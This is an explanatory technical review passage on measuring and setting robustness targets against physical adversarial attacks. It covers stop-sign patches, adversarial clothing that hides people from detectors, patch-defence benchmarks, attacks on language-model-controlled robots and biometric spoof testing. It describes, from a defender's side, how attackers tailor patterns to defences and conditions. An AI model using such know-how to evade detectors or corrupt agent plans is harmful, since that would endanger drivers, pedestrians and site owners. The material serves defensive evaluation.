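For SIB on the detector YOLOv3, the timing of the failures mattered more. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. A *tracker*, which links detections from frame to frame, kept following the sign through the occasional miss. It typically starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it after a longer run of misses. To hide the sign in time, the attacker needs such a run before the car reaches its braking distance.

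The simulator may have underestimated the danger because it dropped each detection independently. The researchers also tried a setting from the Apollo driving software, in which the tracker drops an object after six consecutive misses. If each frame has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that six given frames are all misses is less than one in a million when the misses are independent, but 9.6% when the frames fail together.

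Wang and colleagues also found that standard EOT optimises over the wrong mixture of distances. At constant speed, the number of frames in which a sign appears $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$, so twice as many frames show it at 30 to 60 pixels as at 60 to 120. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally often. Wang and colleagues sampled them in proportion to $1/s^2$, and only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector recognises the clean sign.

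With this change, FTE fooled the detector YOLOv5 in 62.3% of frames instead of 41.0%. Within the critical range, its success rate rose from 26.6% to 57.4%. At 35 mph, the simulated car ran the stop sign in all ten runs instead of none. Over all the attacks and speeds tested, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Even with the original patch, the violation rate at 35 mph ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the tracker and braking strength, so the same frame-level results can endanger one car but not another.

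Timing also matters for false signs. A single fooled frame may be enough to display one on a dashboard, but to make a car brake, a fooled frame must come early enough. On a simulated street, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. One of those, SIB, worked only within about 15 metres of the sign when printed, so the car detected it too late to react.

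### When the attack changes the next frame

An open-loop test feeds a system images recorded in advance. In a closed-loop test, the system's steering and braking determine which images the camera records next. An early error can therefore move the car to where the attack works better or worse. Averages over prerecorded frames don't include this effect.

Several studies from 2026 measure what the vehicle does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which simulates pedestrians in adversarial T-shirts, first checks what the driving system detects and then whether the car stops completely. *AD$^2$* (2026) scores traffic violations and the share of the route completed under camera attacks that occur either at every time step or intermittently. Each driving system also completes the route without an attack, for comparison.

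The comparison without the attack is just as important in a closed loop. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacks driving models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path. The effect on safety varied with the model and the type of incident. One model, Alpamayo1.5, left the road so often without an attack that the attack's added effect on road departures was hard to isolate. An attack can also appear to reduce one type of incident, because an already unstable car may fail in a different way first.

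### Plans and actions

Robots controlled by language models add more steps between an image and its consequences. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, propose reporting two success rates. For $N$ tasks, with $p_i$ the robot's plan in task $i$ and $x_i$ the final state of its surroundings, these are

$$\text{P-ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[p_i\text{ meets the attacker's goal}],\qquad \text{E-ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_i\text{ meets the attacker's goal}].$$

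P-ASR measures an attack's success rate in planning, and E-ASR measures it in execution. If an attack corrupts the plan in 60 of 100 tasks but produces the harmful result in only 15, P-ASR is 60% and E-ASR is 15%. The gap may come from a safety check that blocked the action, or from a robot not skilful enough to carry out the plan. The cause matters to a defender because a more skilful robot would remove the second obstacle.

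Liu and colleagues also suggest dividing E-ASR by P-ASR to estimate roughly how often a corrupted plan leads to harm, which gives 25% here. This ratio overstates the rate if harm sometimes occurs without a corrupted plan. If that happened in 5 of the 15 cases, only 10 of the 60 corrupted plans led to harm, or 17%. A tester who records the plan and outcome of every task can calculate the rate directly. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping such records and testing each attack on tasks that the robot completes when nobody interferes.

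They also want robustness guarantees to cover whole trajectories instead of single frames. A disturbance that barely changes each movement can still carry a robot far off course over a long task. Such an attack might achieve the attacker's goal without ever producing a frame that a tester would count as a success.

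## What robustness target should a defender set when the attacker picks the conditions?

An intruder who wants to pass a security camera unseen can choose the gate, the direction of approach and the hour, but not the traffic at that moment or the noise in the camera's sensor, and usually not the weather. A mean over all conditions treats them all as random, and a maximum treats them all as chosen, so neither describes this situation.

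Let $a$ stand for the attacker's choices and $r$ for whatever stays random, so that a condition is a pair $(a,r)$. Once the attacker has settled on $a$, the probability of success is the average of $s(a,r)$ over $r$. An attacker who knows these probabilities takes the highest. Choosing at random among several options can't do better, because an average never exceeds its largest term. The risk to the defender is therefore

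$$R=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(r\mid a)}\big[s(a,r)\big].$$

The distribution of $r$ depends on $a$ because, for example, headlights are common at night and rare at noon.

| Condition | Who controls it | How it enters the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, gate, side of approach, hour | Attacker | Highest rate over the choices |
| Weather, traffic, sensor noise | Nobody | Average |
| Camera position, lamps, detector, threshold | Defender | Fixed and stated |

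Suppose a defender allows the two invented patches a success rate of at most 80%, which is far too lax for real use but shows how the measures differ. If the defender averages over everything, both patches stay under the limit, at 0.78 and 0.71, although Patch A works every time in cell 1. If the defender takes the maximum over everything, including sensor noise, both patches exceed the limit because each works under at least one condition. A blank sheet of paper would also exceed the limit on any detector that occasionally misses a person by chance. If the attacker chooses the cell and the rest stays random, the risk is 1.00 for Patch A and 0.75 for Patch B, so only Patch A exceeds the limit.

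Attackers often can't choose an exact cell, but they can choose something coarser, such as which gate to enter. Suppose people at the north gate appear equally often in cells 1 and 5, and people at the south gate appear equally often in cells 2, 3 and 4. Patch A then works 55% of the time at the north gate and 93% at the south gate, while Patch B works 70% and 72% of the time. The risk from each patch is its success rate at the gate where it works better, which is 0.93 for Patch A and 0.72 for Patch B. Patch A's best cell is at the north gate, but an attacker who enters there spends half the time in its worst cell.

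The attacker's success rate also depends on what they know before choosing the conditions. Suppose a patch works 90% of the time at the north gate in sunshine and 10% under cloud, with the rates reversed at the south gate. If sunny and cloudy days are equally common, an attacker who commits to a gate in advance succeeds half the time, while one who checks the weather first succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who can wait weeks for fog can, in effect, choose the weather too.

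### When the attacker has only partial control

Yuan and Zhang assume that the attacker fixes the patch to an object and then doesn't fully control how the camera sees it. For example, a person crossing a yard in a patterned shirt can linger where the pattern works best, but still has to walk through the rest of the yard.

Suppose the attacker can make any condition at most $k$ times as likely as it is in ordinary use. Let $w(t)$ be the ordinary probability of condition $t$ and $w'(t)$ its probability under the attacker's influence. Since $w'(t)\le k\,w(t)$,

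$$\sum_t w'(t)s(t)\ \le\ k\sum_t w(t)s(t)=kp,$$

where $p$ is the mean success rate in ordinary use. A probability can't exceed 1, so the attacker gets at most $\min(1,kp)$. If $kp$ is below 1, the attacker reaches this bound by making every successful condition $k$ times as likely and the others rarer. This is the dual form of CVaR, applied to the conditions that suit the attacker best.

To keep success at or below 10%, the defender needs a mean of at most 1% when $k=10$ and at most 0.2% when $k=50$. Probabilistic robustness, which tolerates failure in a small share of conditions, therefore protects against an attacker only if $k$ is small compared with the inverse of that share.

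The defender can estimate $k$ from ordinary use. If one spot accounts for 5% of the camera's views of people and an attacker can stay there for the whole visit, $k$ is 20. If the attacker can stay there for only half the visit, $k$ is 10.

The bound $kp$ is cautious because it assumes that the attacker can pick out exactly the conditions in which the patch works. An attacker who can only move between cells gets at most the average success rate over the $1/k$ of cells where the patch works best. For Patch B at $k=2.5$, that average is 0.75, while $kp$ is above 1 and so is uninformative as a bound.

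Testing each cell takes about as many trials as testing the mean. At 95% confidence, showing that the mean success rate is at most 1% takes 299 independent trials with no successful attack. Showing that the rate in one cell is at most 10% takes 29 such trials, so ten cells take 290. If the ten cells are equally common and the attacker can choose any of them, both tests support the same 10% limit on the risk, but testing each cell also shows where the system is weak.

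### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. To keep that chance at 10%, the defender has to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.5%.

Real attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If 5% of prints always work and the rest never do, an attacker who uses the same print 20 times has only a 5% chance of success, while one who brings a new print each time has a 64% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 64%. The only upper bound that holds without assuming anything about how the attempts depend on each other is $mq$, which is 100% here.

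The defender can often limit $m$, for example by locking an account or sending a guard after the first alarm. Each whole encounter should count as one attempt, because a system that uses detections from earlier frames can fail much more or less often per encounter than per frame.

### A new pattern for each condition and each defence

The attacker also chooses the pattern, so the maximum in $R$ has to run over patterns as well as places. A tester who uses the same patch at every gate will understate the risk if a patch made for one gate would work better there. In the radar simulations of Lemeire and colleagues, for example, attacks worked far better when the attacker knew the viewing angle in advance. Likewise, a pattern made for an unprotected detector may fail against a protected one only because its designer didn't account for the protection.

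To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed four sets of shirts and trousers. They designed one set against the undefended detector Faster R-CNN, one against an adversarially trained version, one against a version with a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network, and one against all three. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector returned no acceptable box for the person.

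The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the frames and both people. LGS and IDBD alter suspicious-looking parts of the picture before it reaches the detector. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Clothes for undefended | Clothes for adversarially trained | Clothes for FNC | Clothes for all three | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
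| Undefended | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 | 38.7 | 76.6 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 85.0 | 99.2 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 | 50.8 | 82.8 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 | 50.4 | 69.5 |

Clothes made to attack the adversarially trained detector worked against it in 76.56% of frames, 14 times as often as clothes made for the undefended detector, which worked against the trained one in only 5.47%. Testing only with clothes made for the undefended detector would make adversarial training look excellent.

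Adversarial training does better on the mean over the four sets, and IDBD does better on the highest rate. But Zhang and colleagues made no set specifically for IDBD, so its highest rate is probably too low. The gap between the two defences is also small for this amount of data. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 frames per test, and frames from one turn of the same person are not independent.

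The fourth set succeeded in 64.84% to 98.44% of frames against nine defences. Two of these, SAC and NAPGuard, look for a patch in the picture. All four sets succeeded exactly as often against these two as against the undefended detector, presumably because neither defence recognised whole garments as patches.

These figures average over a full turn, and the attack was weakest from the side, where little of the pattern is visible. From the front, the fourth set worked more than 80% of the time against every defence. The 64.84% figure therefore understates the threat from an intruder who walks straight towards the camera.

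### Mean and minimum in a defence benchmark

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also has a large digital test. The researchers made 94 types of patch, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, and pasted them onto photographs of people to produce 94,000 images. For each defence, they report the mean and minimum average precision on people, where higher is better.

| Defence | Overall mean | Overall minimum | YOLOv7 mean | YOLOv7 minimum |
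|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 65.14 | – |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 75.95 | 73.90 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 77.74 | 70.48 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 63.66 | 59.34 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 72.71 | 66.18 |

PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet have nearly the same overall mean, but their minimums differ by up to 15 points. The minimum is the better guide for a defender who expects the attacker to pick the most effective patch.

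The overall minimum is too strict because it covers the worst detector as well as the worst patch, and an attacker can't choose the defender's detector. PAD's minimum comes from CenterNet and NutNet's from DDETR. On YOLOv7, PAD has the highest minimum of the four and NutNet the lowest, and NutNet's mean is slightly below the result with no defence. A defender should therefore hold the detector constant and take the minimum over patches only.

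The patches in this test targeted the detectors without their defences. The researchers then designed new patches with full knowledge of each defence. These easily defeated SAC, but PAD held up relatively well. The researchers attribute PAD's result to its large segmentation model, through which an attacker can't easily compute gradients. The result is weak evidence of robustness, because a search without gradients may still succeed, as grid search did for Engstrom and colleagues.

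An attacker can also choose a kind of pattern that the defence wasn't trained on. With the SAC defence, average precision was 51.82 against patches from one common method but only 4.17 against patches from another, AdvCloak. Retraining SAC on a larger collection of patches, which included none from AdvCloak, raised the AdvCloak figure to 71.29. The same retraining barely helped another defence, Adyolo, whose figure rose from 18.29 to 22.36. A test should therefore include at least one attack method that the defence's developer didn't use.

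The results from the printed part of the benchmark match those of the clothes study on camera angle. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of the front, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. Facing the camera is also one of the easiest conditions for a person to choose.

### Fresh trials for the chosen cell

A tester who looks for the weakest cell can easily find one that is weak only by luck. Take 20 cells in which the attack always has a true success rate of 50%, with 10 trials in each. A single cell shows eight or more successes with a probability of 56/1024, or 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

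$$1-(1-0.055)^{20}\approx 0.68,$$

so about two times in three, the tester will find a cell with an apparent rate of 80% or more. New trials in that cell will average 50%.

Fresh trials correct the estimate for the chosen cell, but that cell may not be the one with the highest true rate. If one of the 20 cells had a true rate of 80% and the others 50%, ten trials in each would rank the 80% cell first only a little more than half the time. Retesting several of the highest-scoring cells is safer, and a simulated operational envelope can suggest others to retest.

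A defender can instead require every cell to pass separately at 95% confidence. If any cell truly exceeds the limit, that cell has less than a 5% chance of passing, so the whole system does too. This test therefore needs no correction for the number of cells. But a good system has more chances to fail by bad luck, so each cell needs enough trials to make this unlikely.

### What a worst-case target costs

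A defender may worry that training for the worst conditions will make the system less accurate in ordinary ones. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested this with the same range of rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues. At each training step, their program compares the classifier's output for a picture $x$ with its output for ten randomly transformed versions $x'$. It then adds a penalty for the largest difference $D$ it has found,

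$$\lambda\max_{x'}D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big),$$

to the classifier's usual loss on the worst version. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table gives the percentage of correct labels on untransformed pictures and under the worst of 775 transformations. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Training | SVHN, untransformed | SVHN, worst | CIFAR-10, untransformed | CIFAR-10, worst |
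|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48 | 18.85 | 92.11 | 9.52 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 93.97 | 82.60 | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| Worst of ten | 96.03 | 90.35 | 91.76 | 71.17 |
| Worst of ten with penalty | 96.13 | 92.71 | 90.41 | 77.47 |

On SVHN, worst-case training also raised accuracy on untransformed pictures. On CIFAR-10, compared with standard training, worst-case training with the penalty lowered accuracy on untransformed pictures by 1.7 points but raised worst-case accuracy by 68 points. Training on random transformations did worse than either worst-case method on both measures for both datasets.

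Yang and colleagues also prove that there need be no trade-off if transforming a picture never changes its correct label. A perfect classifier then doesn't need the rotation or shift to identify the label, so it loses nothing by ignoring them. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to ignore them completely. Neither assumption holds in practice, which may explain the small loss on CIFAR-10.

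The worst-case figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by its score on the same test pictures. The study is good evidence that a defender can demand robustness to difficult viewpoints without giving up much accuracy. It contains no adversarial patterns, though, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for printed ones.

Patch defences can also worsen detection when there is no attack, and they can be slow. Zhang and colleagues rendered scenes of people wearing clothes with harmless random patterns. The undefended detector had an average precision of 88.52 on these scenes, and adding SAC lowered it to 48.46. PAD did well in the defence benchmark but needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. A robustness target should therefore come with limits on processing time and on missed detections when there is no attack.

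### Numerical limits for face recognition

Standards for face recognition set numerical targets, and they separate random errors from deliberate attacks. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that the two are separated because error rates on random inputs don't account for an active attacker, so they are a poor measure of how well a system resists one.

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* limits the rate of accepting a randomly chosen wrong face or fingerprint to 1 in 50,000. For its highest security class, it allows fakes of the right person to succeed in up to 7% of attempts, which is 3,500 times that limit.

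The test procedure for faces comes close to measuring $R$. The tester holds a photograph or a mask in front of the phone and moves it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees, and may also bend the photograph or change the light. After finding the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, the tester makes at least ten new attempts there on each of at least ten enrolled faces. The procedure thus takes a maximum over positions and then runs fresh trials, which the selection problem makes necessary.

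Android is less strict about the attacker's choice of fake. The 7% limit applies to all kinds of fake together, and a single kind may succeed up to 40% of the time, although Android strongly recommends at most 7%. An attacker would use the kind that succeeds most often. The minimum of 100 attempts is also small, since seven successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

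The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set a limit that even the most successful kind of fake must meet. To certify a system that compares a live face with an identity document, a laboratory tests 14 kinds of fake. Each kind may succeed in at most 7% of transactions, and all of them together in less than 4%. The system must also stop after five transactions. If a fake succeeded 7% of the time, at least one of five independent transactions would still succeed about 30% of the time.

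Critics of Android's limit want something nearer 1%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. At 1%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 5% of the time. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from the commercial laboratory iBeta, describes an iBeta test that allows only 1%. One version has 300 presentations in total, using five kinds of fake. If the limit applies to the total and each kind gets 60 presentations, three successes are acceptable. All three could come from the same kind, giving that kind a success rate of 5%.

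These numbers are useful precedents, but they don't carry over directly to patches. They concern copies of a particular person's face, and Android's face test explicitly excludes other kinds of attack, such as specially designed patterns. A false unlock also has different consequences from a missed pedestrian. It makes more sense to borrow the procedure and derive the limit from the harm a successful attack could cause at the site.

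### A target for one gate camera

Imagine a warehouse with one camera over its gate. Outside working hours, the software raises an alarm when it detects a person. People can approach from the road or from the car park. The owner expects a determined intruder to try twice, and accepts a 10% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With independent attempts, the limit per encounter is $1-\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 5%. The target could read:

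> The camera stays in its present position and runs the current version of the detector. An intruder wears printed clothes designed with full knowledge of the detector and its defences, and chooses which of two approaches to take and whether to come in daylight or darkness. For each of the four combinations, the intruder reaches the gate without an alarm in at most 5% of encounters, averaged over the weather, traffic and sensor noise at the site. Tests must support this limit at 95% confidence. In fog, a guard watches the gate instead.

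The sentence about fog is included because an intruder can wait for fog. The limit covers every missed intruder, whether or not the pattern caused the miss, since the harm to the owner is the same. The testers should still repeat the walks in clothes without the pattern to find out how much the pattern contributes to the misses.

For each combination, the testers design several patterns against the complete system and choose the best in a pilot. They then film 124 new encounters, using several prints and wearers on different days. The combination passes if the intruder gets through at most twice. If the true rate were 5% or more and the encounters were independent, it would pass less than 5% of the time. A system with a true rate of 0.5% in every combination has about a 90% chance of passing all four tests, but one with a rate of 1% has only a 58% chance.

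Suppose the intruder gets through this many times out of 124:

| Approach | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 1 |
| Car park | 2 | 6 |

The mean is 1.8%, which would easily pass a 5% limit on the average, but the camera does not meet its target because of the car park in darkness. The observed rate there is 4.8%, just under the limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 9%, which would give an intruder with two attempts a 17% chance of success. The owner might put up a lamp, but its light would also reach the road, so the testers would have to design new patterns for both approaches at night and film both again.
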